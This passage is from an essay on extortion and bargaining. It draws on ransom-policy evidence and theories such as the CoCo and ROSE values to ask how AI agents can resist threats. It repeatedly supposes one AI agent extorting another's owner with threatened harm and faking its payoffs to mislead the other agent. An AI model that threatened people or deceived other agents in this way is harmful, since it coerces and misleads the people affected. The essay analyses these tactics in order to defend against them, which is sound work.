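Hostages from countries that refuse to pay ransoms have fared worse. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union outside Britain, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Across all types of captor, 43% of American hostages had died, were still captive or were unaccounted for, compared with 19% of all Western hostages. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages.

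It's less clear how much of this difference comes from refusing to pay. Jihadist groups were at war with the United States and had their own reasons for killing Americans. ISIS and its precursors killed 13 of the 41 murdered American hostages that New America counts. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* also includes only cases that researchers could find through public sources and a charity, Hostage US. A family that paid quietly and got someone back within a week might never appear in such a database, which would make the recorded cases worse than the typical one.

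Some comparisons help separate the effect of a government's payment policy from the effect of captors' hostility toward its country. ISIS held four Americans and 16 continental Europeans in Syria. All four Americans died, but ISIS released 14 of the Europeans. Jihadists regarded both France and the United States as enemies, yet they released French hostages at much higher rates than American ones. Both comparisons suggest that payment matters. The British figures are harder to interpret. Jihadist captors murdered 32% of British hostages and other captors murdered only 6%, although the British government refused to pay in both cases. Jenkins notes that some of the other captors wanted cash and that private parties paid it.

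France's experience is closer to a before-and-after test. In 2010, French forces tried to rescue Michel Germaneau, an aid worker held by al-Qaeda's North African branch, and his captors murdered him after the raid failed. President Sarkozy then promised fewer ransoms and more rescues. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database, 12 occurred after that raid. However, at least five of the 12, including Germaneau's, followed from attempted or threatened rescues, so those deaths don't show the effect of refusal alone. France also kept paying some ransoms, including to ISIS in 2014.

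A rough calculation can combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose jihadists take 100 Americans while the government refuses to pay, and kill 47 of them. If the government paid, the number taken might rise by 87%, the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, to 187. If refusal accounts for the whole difference in death rates between Americans and other Westerners, captors would kill 12% of the 187, or about 22 people, so paying would save lives. If refusal accounts for only half the difference and hostility for the rest, they would kill about 55, so refusing would save lives. The two policies would lead to the same number of deaths if refusal accounted for a little over 60% of the difference, and neither study shows whether the true share is higher or lower.

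The calculation leaves out the suffering of the 87 extra hostages and the violence that their ransoms would pay for. The amount of violence depends on the group. Ransoms became a main source of money for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen, but New America estimates that they made up at most 4% of ISIS's income in 2014.

### Italy's attempt to stop families from paying

A government's refusal to pay doesn't stop families from paying. Italy tried to prevent them from doing so, so that kidnappers would have nothing to gain. Its authorities could already freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's family, and a law of March 1991 made the freeze mandatory. The law also restricted insurance against kidnapping.

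Kidnapping in Italy almost disappeared, but the timing suggests that the law played a smaller part than people often credit it with. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (the Calabrian mafia), Barbieri and Mete (2021) built a database of Italian kidnappings from police records and published case histories. They counted 511 between 1974 and 1984, or 46 a year, and 102 from 1985 to 1994, or about ten a year. Most of the fall therefore came years before the law. The usual alternative explanation is that the gangs found drug trafficking safer and more profitable. Barbieri and Mete add that kidnapping had become a political embarrassment, which put governments under pressure to end it.

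Paying doesn't always work either, as one of their cases shows. Gangsters abducted Cesare Casella in Pavia in January 1988 and demanded eight billion lire. They lowered this to one billion, which his family paid that August. The kidnappers called the payment a first instalment, kept Casella and asked for two billion more. A magistrate froze the relatives' bank accounts, which the law did not yet require, and later used a ransom handover to ambush the gang. Police captured one of the kidnappers, who sent messages from prison to keep Casella alive. Casella freed himself in January 1990.

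The law may also have changed how long kidnappers held their victims. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) studied 134 victims in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 with a survival model, which estimates how different factors change the chance that a captivity ends on any given day. The model showed no significant effect of the law before it allowed for a decades-long trend toward longer captivities. With that trend included, the daily chance of release was about three times higher under the law.

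That average combines two groups of kidnappings after 1991. Some ended within a few days, before the authorities could act, while others lasted around 200 days. Detotto and colleagues suggest that families who couldn't settle quickly had to raise money secretly through friends, which took time. Some families didn't report the crime, so the shortest cases may be missing from the data. Only about 13% of the victims were taken after the law came into force, and the study excludes hostages who died, so it can't show whether the freeze got anyone killed.

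*Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015), a study of Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012, found that hostage deaths became more common when the penalty for kidnapping rose. This was because killing the hostage then added less to the kidnapper's punishment. Deaths fell again after the state raised the penalty for murder. *Ransom Kidnapping* (Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, 2019), an encyclopedia entry, concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may have unintended effects on deaths and on how long hostages are held.

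The freeze was also hard to sustain politically. In 1996, five years after it became mandatory, Campus, Caruso and colleagues proposed a bill in the Italian Senate to change it (*Modifica alle misure in materia di sequestri di persona*). They cited a former anti-mafia prosecutor in Sardinia who had called the rule absurd, uncivilised and discriminatory. Kidnappers who followed the debate had some reason to think the state might relent.

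A ban on ransomware payments would face similar problems. Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's data, often after copying it, so that attackers can demand money. An organisation forbidden to pay could pay through an intermediary or keep the attack secret, as some Italian families did. Reported payments and reported attacks would then fall whether or not the ban deterred attackers. To judge such a ban, researchers would need a count of attacks that doesn't rely on victims' reports, and a separate record of what happened to the organisations that didn't pay.

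### What carries over to AI agents

Kidnappers often didn't know their victims' nationality, let alone their governments' ransom policies. An AI that inspects the program of Bob's agent before acting should be easier to deter. But one that broke into thousands of systems and sorted through the victims afterwards would be more like the gangs that seize whoever is nearby, because it would already have Bob's files by the time it learned that his agent refuses to pay.

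A commitment that software keeps without exception would also rule out the quiet deals that have saved hostages. Most Americans kidnapped in the two years after a 2015 reform of US hostage policy came home, and Jenkins thinks someone probably made concessions in some of those cases. The government could keep its official position while a family, an employer or an ally made a deal. If Bob's agent controlled all his money and could never make an exception, nobody could quietly pay for him. The death rates in the hostage studies come from policies with many exceptions, so they may understate the harm from a policy with none.

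If Bob could still pay without his agent, Alice's agent could make its demand to him directly, as Argentina's guerrillas did with the companies. Bob would then lose his 30 even though his agent never paid.

Other people's payments can also make it profitable to carry out a threat against someone who refuses. Jenkins notes that captors who hold several hostages may kill some of them to frighten the others' families or governments into paying. In the running example, Alice loses 10 if her agent harms Bob. But if the harm persuades one other target to pay 30, she comes out 20 ahead, so Bob's refusal no longer deters her agent. A single refuser among many payers could therefore be an attractive victim, though this incentive would disappear if all the targets' agents refused.

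Catching the kidnappers, the most effective remedy in the hostage record, may work less well against software. Police who arrest a gang end its kidnappings, but shutting down one copy of an AI agent leaves the others running. Kidnappers also have to feed and guard their hostages, and they risk arrest every day. In the model that Detotto and colleagues use, lower costs of holding a hostage lead to longer captivities, because the captors can wait for more money. An AI agent that holds stolen data has almost no such costs, so it could wait for months and threaten thousands of people at once. If copying allowed threateners to make twenty times as many threats, Bob would face twice as many as before even if refusal prevented nine in ten.

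## Is there a fair settlement that threats cannot shift?

An agent that refuses to give in to threats still has to make deals. Suppose Bob's agent and Alice's agent can create 100 units of value together and have to agree on how to divide it. If Alice's agent asks for 95, a rule against yielding to threats doesn't help Bob's agent decide whether to accept, because Alice's agent hasn't openly threatened anything. Bob's agent needs a standard for what counts as a fair share. That standard shouldn't change when Alice gains a new way to hurt Bob, or she could profit from it without ever making a threat.

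### Nash's solution and the disagreement point

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known standard in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Under it, the two sides choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions. The bargainers shouldn't settle on an agreement if another would make both better off. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the result, and neither should changing the units in which each side measures its satisfaction.

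In his example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his, so the product of their gains is 60. If Jack kept the toy, Bill would gain 8 and Jack 6, and the product would fall to 48.

When the two sides can pay each other, the rule simplifies to giving each side the same gain in money. If Alice and Bob can create 100 together and get 0 apart, each receives 50. If Bob could earn 20 elsewhere, the deal would add only 80, so he would get 20 plus half of the 80, for a total of 60, and Alice would get 40.

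It seems reasonable for Bob to get more when he has a better alternative to a deal. But the same calculation gives Alice more if she can make having no deal worse for Bob. Nash left this problem out of his 1950 paper by considering only cases in which neither side could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

Some economists think power affects the outcome even more than Nash's rule implies. In *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, Esteban and Sákovics (2008) imagine two siblings dividing an inheritance of ten euros. If they fight, they waste seven, and the stronger sibling gets two and the weaker gets one. Under Nash's rule, they split the seven equally, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings would first agree to secure the two and the one, then face a similar dispute over the remaining seven, and so on, until the whole inheritance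 is divided two to one, or about 6.67 and 3.33. Esteban and Sákovics mean this as an account of what people will agree to, whether or not it is fair.

### When each side chooses its threat

Nash took up threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In this model, known as variable-threat bargaining, each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail. These choices fix the disagreement point, and the sides then apply Nash's earlier solution. The model assumes that both sides can commit to their choices.

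When the two sides are bargaining over money, it is easy to work out what each will choose. Suppose that failure would leave Alice with *a* and Bob with *b*, and that the most they can make together is *M*. Alice gets *a* plus half of what the deal adds, which comes to *M*/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2. Her agent can therefore raise her share as much by lowering Bob's fallback by 1 as by raising hers by 1.

Adam Kalai, a computer scientist, and Ehud Kalai, an economist, turned this into a formula in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011). Their cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, starts by giving each side half of the largest joint payoff. It then adds half the value of a second, imaginary game to one side's share and subtracts the same amount from the other's. In this second game, each side tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible, which makes it zero-sum, meaning that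 whatever one side gains, the other loses.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates the formula with two hot-dog vendors. A beach has 200 customers and an airport has 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers equally if they go to the same place. If they compete, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. They would make the most together, $680, if the first had the beach to himself and the second went to the airport. In the imaginary game, the first vendor can secure a lead of $200 by going to the beach. The CoCo value therefore gives him 340 + 100 = $440 and the second vendor 340 − 100 = $240. They reach these amounts if the first vendor pays the second $160 to stay away from the beach.

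The second vendor's threat is only to compete, which he would do anyway, so the settlement looks fair. The CoCo value also has strong theoretical support. Kalai and Kalai point out that several earlier theories of bargaining and arbitration give the same answer when the two sides can pay each other. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) applies a similar decomposition to bargaining problems and arrives at Nash's 1950 solution. Anyone who objects to how threats influence one of these solutions will probably object to the others for the same reason.

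### How much a button is worth

Now Alice also has a button that, if pressed, does 10 of harm to her and 100 to Bob. They can still create 100 together, and each still gets 0 apart if she doesn't press it. In the imaginary game, pressing it puts her 90 ahead of Bob. Half of 90 is 45, so the CoCo value gives Alice 50 + 45 = 95 and Bob 50 − 45 = 5. Alice gets 45 more because she has the button, even though her agent never presses it or mentions it.

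This effect has no limit. If the button did 300 of harm, Alice would get 195 and Bob would get −95, leaving him much worse off than if he had never met her. If Alice and Bob had nothing to create together, as in the original threat, the 100-harm button would still entitle her to 45, which is more than the 30 her agent demanded.

A standard like this encourages both sides to arm. If Bob acquires the same button, the two buttons cancel out and each side gets 50 again. Suppose a button costs 20 to build. Each side gains 45 by building one, whether or not the other side has one, so both build and each ends up with 30. The forum author Diffractor makes a similar point in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. An agent that invents something its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it.

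To avoid this, a theory has to give up at least one of the five conditions from which Kalai and Kalai derive the CoCo value. The problem comes from the condition that a player should never get less because it has gained an extra option. They defend this condition by arguing that an arbitrator should reward people for revealing what they can do, or at least not punish them, because such information helps the group find the best plan. An agent that expected to lose from revealing a useful skill might hide it.

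Diffractor uses the game of Chicken to show why the condition is wrong. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If someone gives him a steering wheel, his opponent can reasonably expect him to swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes him worse off.

The same applies to the button. If a fault in Alice's equipment were certain to harm Bob unless he paid for a repair, he would have good reason to pay. The condition implies that he should pay her at least as much if she can also choose not to harm him. But once she has that choice, paying her gives her a reason to threaten him.

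### Fallbacks that nobody would regret

Diffractor's first attempt at a replacement changes the disagreement point. Under the CoCo value, the only reason Alice's agent plans to press the button if talks fail is that the plan improves her share of the deal. If talks did fail, she would be better off if it didn't press the button. Diffractor suggests allowing only fallbacks in which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other side does. Alice loses 10 and gains nothing if the button is pressed, so the fallback is 0 for each side and the shares return to 50 and 50.

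One difficulty is that many games have several fallbacks like this, and some favour one side. Another is that a small change in payoffs can greatly change the result. If Alice loses 1 by pressing the button, the fallback excludes it and she gets 50. If she gains 1 by pressing it, harming Bob becomes her best fallback and her share rises to 100.5. One commenter on the post noted that agents would have an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. In this example, Alice would do better with an agent that slightly prefers to hurt Bob.

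The same commenter suggested basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when bargaining breaks down. That would keep the disagreement point realistic, but agents that usually reach agreement would have few breakdowns to base it on. Threateners would also benefit from often carrying out their threats.

### How the ROSE value works

Diffractor's next proposal, the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), came out of a list of ten desired properties that can't all hold at once. A good settlement should produce the largest possible total and give each side at least what it could secure alone. Duplicate options shouldn't affect it, and small changes in what people want should change it only slightly. It should also be threat-resistant, which means it stays the same when every player is given buttons that destroy set amounts of the other players' payoffs without reducing their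 own. The amounts can differ, so Alice might have a powerful button and Bob a useless one. Diffractor calls the game with these buttons added a destruction game.

In the simplest case, only Bob can act, and Alice can only pay him. Suppose Bob would get 41 by doing what is best for himself, while a different act would bring the two of them 60 in total. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob just enough to make him choose the second act. He ends up with 41, plus perhaps a cent, and she keeps 19.

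Diffractor proves that this is the only settlement in the simple case that meets five of the conditions. The proof begins with a smaller game in which Bob can choose either the settlement or acts that leave Alice at least 19. Alice is sure of 19 and Bob can secure 41, so they must get exactly that. Threat resistance means that giving Bob the power to destroy payoffs doesn't change this result. Restoring his other acts doesn't change it either, because he could already produce the same payoffs by choosing the settlement and destroying part of it. The last step restores the original game by removing Bob's destructive power and his option to choose the settlement directly. Bob can't gain by losing options, and he can still secure 41 on his own, so he gets 41 and Alice gets 19.

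When both sides can act, the ROSE value averages two imaginary games, one in which each side moves first. In the hot-dog example, if the first vendor moves first, he goes to the beach. His rival could make $100 there or $80 at the airport, so the first vendor pays him $20 to go to the airport. That leaves the first vendor with $580 and his rival with $100. If the second vendor moves first, he goes to the beach. The first vendor could then make $300 at the beach or $240 at the airport, so the second pays him $60 to leave and keeps $140. The first vendor can do better by guaranteeing his rival that $140 and taking the beach himself, which leaves him $540. Averaging the two games gives the first vendor $560 and the second $120.

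In general, the ROSE value gives each side half of the largest joint payoff, plus or minus half the difference between what the two sides could extract by moving first. A side can extract the largest total available after its move, minus what the other side could get by acting only in its own interest.

A destructive button doesn't raise that amount. If Alice uses it against Bob, the total and what Bob could get by looking after himself both fall by the amount of harm. These reductions cancel, and Alice still bears the cost of pressing the button. The table compares the two values, assuming half of the joint 100 arrives in each side's account.

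| Alice's button | CoCo value: Alice, Bob | ROSE value: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Costs her 10, harms Bob by 100 | 95, 5 | 50, 50 |
| Costs her 10, harms Bob by 300 | 195, −95 | 50, 50 |
| Gains her 5, harms Bob by 100 | 102.5, −2.5 | 55, 45 |

In the last row, Alice would press the button for its own sake, so Bob pays her the 5 she gives up by leaving it alone. The payment doesn't depend on how much pressing it would harm him. This also removes the sudden jump that spoiled the earlier proposal.

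### More than two players

Bargaining among several agents is harder to analyse because they can form groups and pool their threats. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* studies a game in which every possible group chooses a joint threat. When players can pay each other, two conditions single out one settlement. It is closely related to the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing what a group produces. Under that rule, each member receives the amount it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

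Diffractor first tried to extend the ROSE value by applying the Shapley value to contests between two teams, but a counterexample ruled this out. In it, a bomb in a shared house will explode unless someone puts a dollar into it, and the bomb counts as a player that loses 1 by not exploding. Whichever team has the bomb must pay the dollar, so nearly every team is 1 worse off when the bomb joins. The rule therefore gives the bomb a value only slightly above −1. Since the bomb would get 0 by exploding, it has no reason to accept the settlement.

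The final version puts all the players in a random order. Each player can pay those after it to cooperate, and the later players then claim whatever they add to the total. Averaging over all the orders gives the ROSE value. Diffractor shows that, for any number of players, the ROSE value produces the largest total, gives everyone at least what they could secure alone and stays the same in every destruction game.

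The calculation could become very large, because the number of possible orders grows from six with three agents to more than 3.6 million with ten. Diffractor suggests averaging a random sample of orders, but no one has yet shown how to calculate the result for even one order efficiently.

### Threats with conditions attached

The proof of threat resistance covers only harm that a player inflicts regardless of what the others do. It therefore doesn't cover the threat Alice's agent made at the start, which was to harm Bob only if his agent refused to pay 30. Diffractor acknowledges in the same post that such conditional threats can shift the ROSE value somewhat.

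Suppose that paying the 30 is one of Bob's possible moves in the running example. If Alice's agent moves first, it can commit to the threat, and Bob's best response is to pay. If Bob's agent moves first, it declines to pay, and Alice's agent has nothing to gain by harming him. Alice gets 30 in the first case and 0 in the second, so Bob pays her 15 under the ROSE value. Under the CoCo value, he would pay her 45.

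Diffractor defends the formula by arguing that what Alice earns from conditional threats depends on what she gets out of them, and that threatening worse harm doesn't earn her more. That is true if her demand stays the same, since Bob would still pay 15 if the threatened harm were 1,000. But Alice can demand more when she threatens worse harm. Threatening harm of 100 could force Bob to pay up to 100, and Alice would then get 50 under the formula. If she threatened harm of 1,000, the main limit would be how much money Bob had.

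One commenter questioned whether a settlement should resist all such pressure. Suppose one person could steal another's gold and put it to better use, but the owner could defend it. Under the ROSE value, the owner hands over the gold, and the would-be thief pays the owner as much as the owner could have made from it. The commenter thought this was fine. Bob's case is different because Alice's agent would create the danger only to get paid for removing it.

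If both sides become skilled at conditional threats, Diffractor expects the result to approach a coin toss in which the winner gets everything it wants. Bob would then do reasonably well on average only if his agent were as good at making threats as Alice's. In the comments, Diffractor reported finding another candidate that provably avoids the problem, but said it still needed a lot of work.

### Why the baker is paid almost nothing

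Another objection in the comments is that the ROSE value can leave an honest seller with almost nothing. A baker has made some bread and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The ROSE value sets the price at one cent, because the baker gains nothing by throwing the bread away and the smallest payment is enough to make him hand it over. The CoCo value would give him half of what the bread is worth to the customer.

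The commenter who raised the problem also proposed a partial solution: agree on a price before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, the customer would have to promise $1.01. If there were only a 50% chance that she would want the bread, she could promise $2.02, to be paid only if she wanted it. This covers the baker's costs but leaves him almost no profit.

The objection is serious because the baker's refusal to hand over the bread has the same structure as some threats. In both cases, one side can leave the other worse off than it might have been, without losing anything itself. A formula based only on payoffs doesn't reflect that Alice's customer has a right to be left unharmed but no right to free bread. It would need a baseline to separate the two cases, and people disagree about what that baseline should be.

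The same weakness affects anyone who does a favour. Kalai and Kalai describe a game in which one player can give up $1 so that the other gains $3. The CoCo value gives each of them $1, but the ROSE value gives the whole $2 net benefit to the player who did nothing. If Bob supplied data that earned Alice 100, and all the money went to her, the ROSE value would only cover his costs.

The result also depends on how someone describes the deal. When Diffractor treats a sale as a bargain that both sides must agree to, the price of an item worth $5 to one person and $13 to the other is $9, halfway between. The baker would get a similar price if he and his customer described their deal that way. An agent that used the ROSE value would therefore need a rule for describing deals, and the other side would have a reason to argue for a different description.

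### Choosing between several ROSE points

The ROSE value gives a single settlement when the two sides can pay each other. Otherwise, there may be several settlements with equally good claims to being fair, called ROSE points. Diffractor gives an example with three.

These points depend less on the disagreement point than Nash's solution does. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 to divide and can't bring any other money into the deal. Each one's agent works out the best result for its side that the other would still accept, and the settlement lies halfway between the two results. If Bob could earn 20 elsewhere, Alice could ask for at most 80, so he would get 60, as under Nash's rule. If failure would instead cost Bob 100, Alice still couldn't ask for more than the 100 on the table, and each side would get 50. However, if Bob had savings that the deal could include, Alice's agent could ask for those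 as well, and the harm to Bob would again affect the settlement.

Diffractor concludes from this that each side should do at least as well as it would if they tossed a coin and the winner picked its favourite outcome among those the loser would not walk away from. Every ROSE point satisfies this rule, but Nash's solution sometimes doesn't.

If the sides prefer different ROSE points, Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over which to use. If they fail to agree, each side gets what it would have got at the ROSE point that is worst for it. Each round should leave less to argue about, so they could stop after about ten rounds without losing much. A commenter objected that a stubborn player could still threaten to destroy everything over the small amount that remained. Diffractor replied that nobody can stop an opponent from doing this, but an agent can make sure that the opponent doesn't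 gain from it. Another commenter suspected that all the original points might remain after every round, and Diffractor hasn't proved that the process works.

Diffractor also leaves open whether every game without payments has a ROSE point, because the general existence proof relies on a condition the ROSE value doesn't meet. The uniqueness proof is fully convincing only in the simple case where one side acts and the other pays. Diffractor later extended the proof to two players who can both act, but wasn't satisfied with the conditions it required.

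### Why would the other side accept it?

The largest gap is between the formula and how actual agents behave. Diffractor lists as an open problem how to derive the ROSE value from more basic assumptions about agents. Without such a derivation, there is no reason to expect Alice's agent to settle for 50 if it believes it can get 95. Esteban and Sákovics would expect the agent's power to determine the outcome.

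The CoCo value has a similar problem. Kalai and Kalai note that when players can sign binding contracts, very many outcomes can be stable, and they offer their value as a natural one to settle on. One commenter similarly defended the ROSE value as a norm that people might adopt because agents following it would have less reason to develop ways of hurting each other. Developers could agree on such a norm before their agents met, when none of them knew which side would hold the button.

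Bob's agent would still meet agents that didn't share the norm. Suppose it insists on 50, and a share *e* of the agents it deals with insist on 95 and harm Bob by 100 when it refuses. Bob then gets 50 − 150*e* on average, compared with 5 if his agent always accepted 5. Insisting on the fair share is better only when *e* is below 0.3, the same threshold as for refusing the original threat. Two agents that sincerely disagreed about what was fair could also end up fighting, unless they sometimes accepted slightly unfair offers.

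## Can a defender yield sometimes without inviting more threats?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-developed functional decision theory, proposed a way for an agent to accept unfair deals without encouraging them. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) imagines two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. Each program gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always cheat. Suppose one insists on cheating once while the other always cooperates, which would give the first 14 and the second 9. The second would get 1 more by agreeing than if both always cheated, but then any program that read its code would offer it the same bad deal.

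Yudkowsky suggests that an agent can accept less than its fair share as long as the other side also gets less than it would from a fair deal. For example, it could accept 10 for itself and 11 for an opponent that would have got 12 by dealing fairly. This wastes some value, but it lets two agents that honestly disagree about fairness avoid a fight. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the idea into a formal procedure. In one example, each of two players thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. They end up with about 0.77 each, but would have got 1 each by cooperating fully.

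### Accepting a bad offer some of the time

The 2013 rule needs deals that fall between a fair outcome and a fight, and some disputes don't have any. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of $10, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. But the responder can create an outcome in between by accepting only some of the time, at random. Suppose a fair split is $5 each, and the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6. If the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, the proposer gets just under $5 on average and would have done slightly better by offering $5.

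Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an entry in an online reference work, gives a formula for how often to yield when two players split $10. The responder accepts an offer of *x* dollars, where *x* is below 5, with probability (5 / (10 − *x*))^1.01. The exponent keeps the proposer's average gain slightly below the $5 it would get from an even split. The responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer averages $4.98 and the responder averages $3.32. It accepts an offer of $1 about 55% of the time. A responder that rejected every offer below $5 would get nothing in either case.

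Good incentives seem to require some waste. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that any bargaining solution that avoids waste gives agents a reason to lie about what they want. Arbital also notes that nobody had derived the rule from a formal theory of how such agents decide.

### The limit on yielding to a threat

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) applies the same rule to threats. The defending agent yields with a probability just low enough that the threatener would have done better by dealing fairly.

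Let *q* now stand for the probability that the defending agent yields. Let *W* be what the threatener gets if the agent yields, *L* what it gets if the agent refuses and it carries out the threat, and *F* what it would get from fair dealing. Threatening brings it *qW* + (1 − *q*)*L* on average. This is less than *F* when

*q* < (*F* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

In the ultimatum game, an offer of 4 gives *W* = 6, *L* = 0 and *F* = 5, so the limit is 5/6.

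In the running example, Alice gets 0 from fair dealing because she has no claim on Bob's money. A threat gains her 30*q* − 10(1 − *q*) on average, so the limit on *q* is 0.25, which matches the 75% chance of refusal needed to deter her agent. For any threat between sides with nothing to share, the limit is cost / (demand + cost), where cost is what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat.

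This formula doesn't include the harm to Bob, so his agent would still have to refuse more than three times in four if Alice's agent threatened him with 10,000 of harm instead of 100.

If the threatener loses nothing by doing the harm, the limit is zero and the agent should always refuse. The formula would give the same answer for a mortgage lender's lawful demand, so the agent has to check that it isn't facing a demand of that kind before applying the formula.

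### Why the rule helps more in Chicken

In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2, which Samin treats as the fair outcome. If one driver commits to going straight, the formula limits the other, the defender, to swerving at most 102/105 of the time, or about 97%. If the defender swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver gets an average of 1.85, less than the 2 he would get from the coin toss. The defender loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 if he never swerves.

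The rule helps Bob much less. If Alice's agent threatens him anyway and his agent yields with probability close to 0.25, he loses about 82.5 on average. He would lose 100 if his agent always refused and 30 if it always yielded.

The difference comes from how much each threatener risks compared with what it could win. The driver who goes straight could end up 3 above the fair outcome or 102 below it, so even a small chance of a crash deters him. Alice's agent risks 10 to win 30, so only a high chance of refusal deters it. The table shows how the result changes with the cost to Alice.

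| Cost to Alice of carrying out the threat | Limit on Bob's agent's chance of yielding | Bob's average loss at the limit if threatened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 98 |
| 10 | 25% | 82.5 |
| 30 | 50% | 65 |
| 100 | 77% | 46 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 32 |

The rule also raises the share of threateners that can ignore the agent's policy before Bob would be better off paying, from 30% under refusal to about 36%. In Chicken, never swerving is better than always swerving only if fewer than 3% of opponents ignore the policy, but the rule raises that limit to about half of opponents.

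The rule is therefore most useful when carrying out the threat would also be a disaster for the threatener. It is little better than refusing when a software agent can do the harm with almost no loss to itself.

### Threateners that don't adjust

The rule deters a threatener only if the threatener adjusts to it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) argues that we shouldn't be confident that it will. The defending agent doesn't adjust its policy to the threatener's, because that would make it exploitable. A threatener can reason the same way and make its demands regardless of the agent's policy, hoping that enough targets will give in. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) similarly questions whether very intelligent agents would coordinate easily.

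Yielding close to the limit makes this problem worse, because the threatener then loses very little by ignoring the policy. If Bob's agent always refuses, Alice loses 10 on each threat. If it yields 24% of the time, she loses only 0.4 on average. A threatening agent that learned by trial and error would need to make several thousand threats to be reasonably sure that it was losing, and about three-quarters of those threats would end in someone being harmed. If Bob's agent yielded only 10% of the time, the average loss would be 6, and the threatener could learn this from fewer than twenty threats.

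Learning may be slow even in simpler games. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2022) discuss an earlier argument, based on theory and experiments, that we shouldn't expect proposers in the ultimatum game to learn the offer that standard theory predicts.

### What if the agent doesn't know the threatener's payoffs?

To calculate the limit, Bob's agent needs to know how much Alice would gain if it yielded and how much she would lose by carrying out the threat. It can see what she demands, but it usually has to guess how much she would lose.

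Overestimating how often Bob's agent can safely yield is much worse than underestimating it. Suppose one threatener in ten ignores the policy. Half of the others would lose 10 by carrying out the threat, and half would lose only 2, so the limit on yielding is 25% for the first group and about 6% for the second. If the agent yields 24% of the time, it deters the first group but not the second. Just over half of all threateners then make the threat, and Bob loses about 46 per encounter, which is worse than always yielding. If the agent yields 6% of the time, it deters both groups and Bob loses 9.6. He would lose 10 by always refusing, so the cautious rate helps him very little.

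Samin advises an agent to refuse if it knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. If it has some information, it can yield with a probability low enough that the threat is certain not to be worth making. Following this advice, Bob's agent would behave almost exactly like one that never yields, unless it had good evidence about Alice's costs.

Alice's agent also has a reason to mislead Bob's agent. Suppose Alice would really lose 10, but her agent convinces Bob's that she would lose 100. Bob's agent would then put the limit at 77%, and if it yielded that often, each threat would gain Alice about 21 on average. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) studies this type of deception, in which a player fakes its payoffs to an opponent that commits to a strategy first.

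Alice may not know how much she would really lose by carrying out the threat either. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat can make the threatener's later threats more believable. It says the overall effect on the threatener's reputation is probably bad in most cases, though this is far from clear. If Alice's agent expects to gain 8 in later encounters by harming Bob, the loss of 10 becomes a net loss of 2.

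The policies of other potential targets matter too, because Alice's agent may be unable to tell them apart. Suppose a tenth of the agents it meets always pay and the rest yield 24% of the time. On average, these agents yield about 32% of the time, so Alice's agent gains by threatening all of them. The others would have to yield less than 17% of the time to deter it. If a quarter of agents always paid, the rest couldn't deter it even by always refusing. Arbital suggests that a similar problem might explain why people reject low offers more often than the rule recommends. In the figures it cites, people accept an offer of $3 out of $10 only 45% of the time, whereas the rule would have them accept about 71% of the time. Rejecting low offers more often gives proposers less reason to make them in the hope of meeting someone who readily accepts.

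### Proving that the choice is random

Bob's agent also has to show that it will follow the stated probability, because it has a reason to cheat. When the threat is believable and the random draw comes out as a refusal, Bob would lose 70 less if the agent ignored the result and paid. If Alice's agent suspects that Bob's agent will keep drawing until the result allows it to pay, the rule no longer deters Alice's agent.

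Bob's agent also has to make its random draw after the threat arrives, using a number that can't be predicted from its code. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) explains that committing to a probability is different from choosing at random between two commitments, because in the second case the other player sees the result before acting. If Alice's agent could see the draw in advance, it would threaten Bob whenever the result was "pay" and leave him alone otherwise. Bob would then lose 30 about a quarter of the time, or an average of 7.5 per encounter, to threateners that the rule should have deterred. The two agents could also generate the number together, so that neither controlled it, but Alice's agent might decline to take part.

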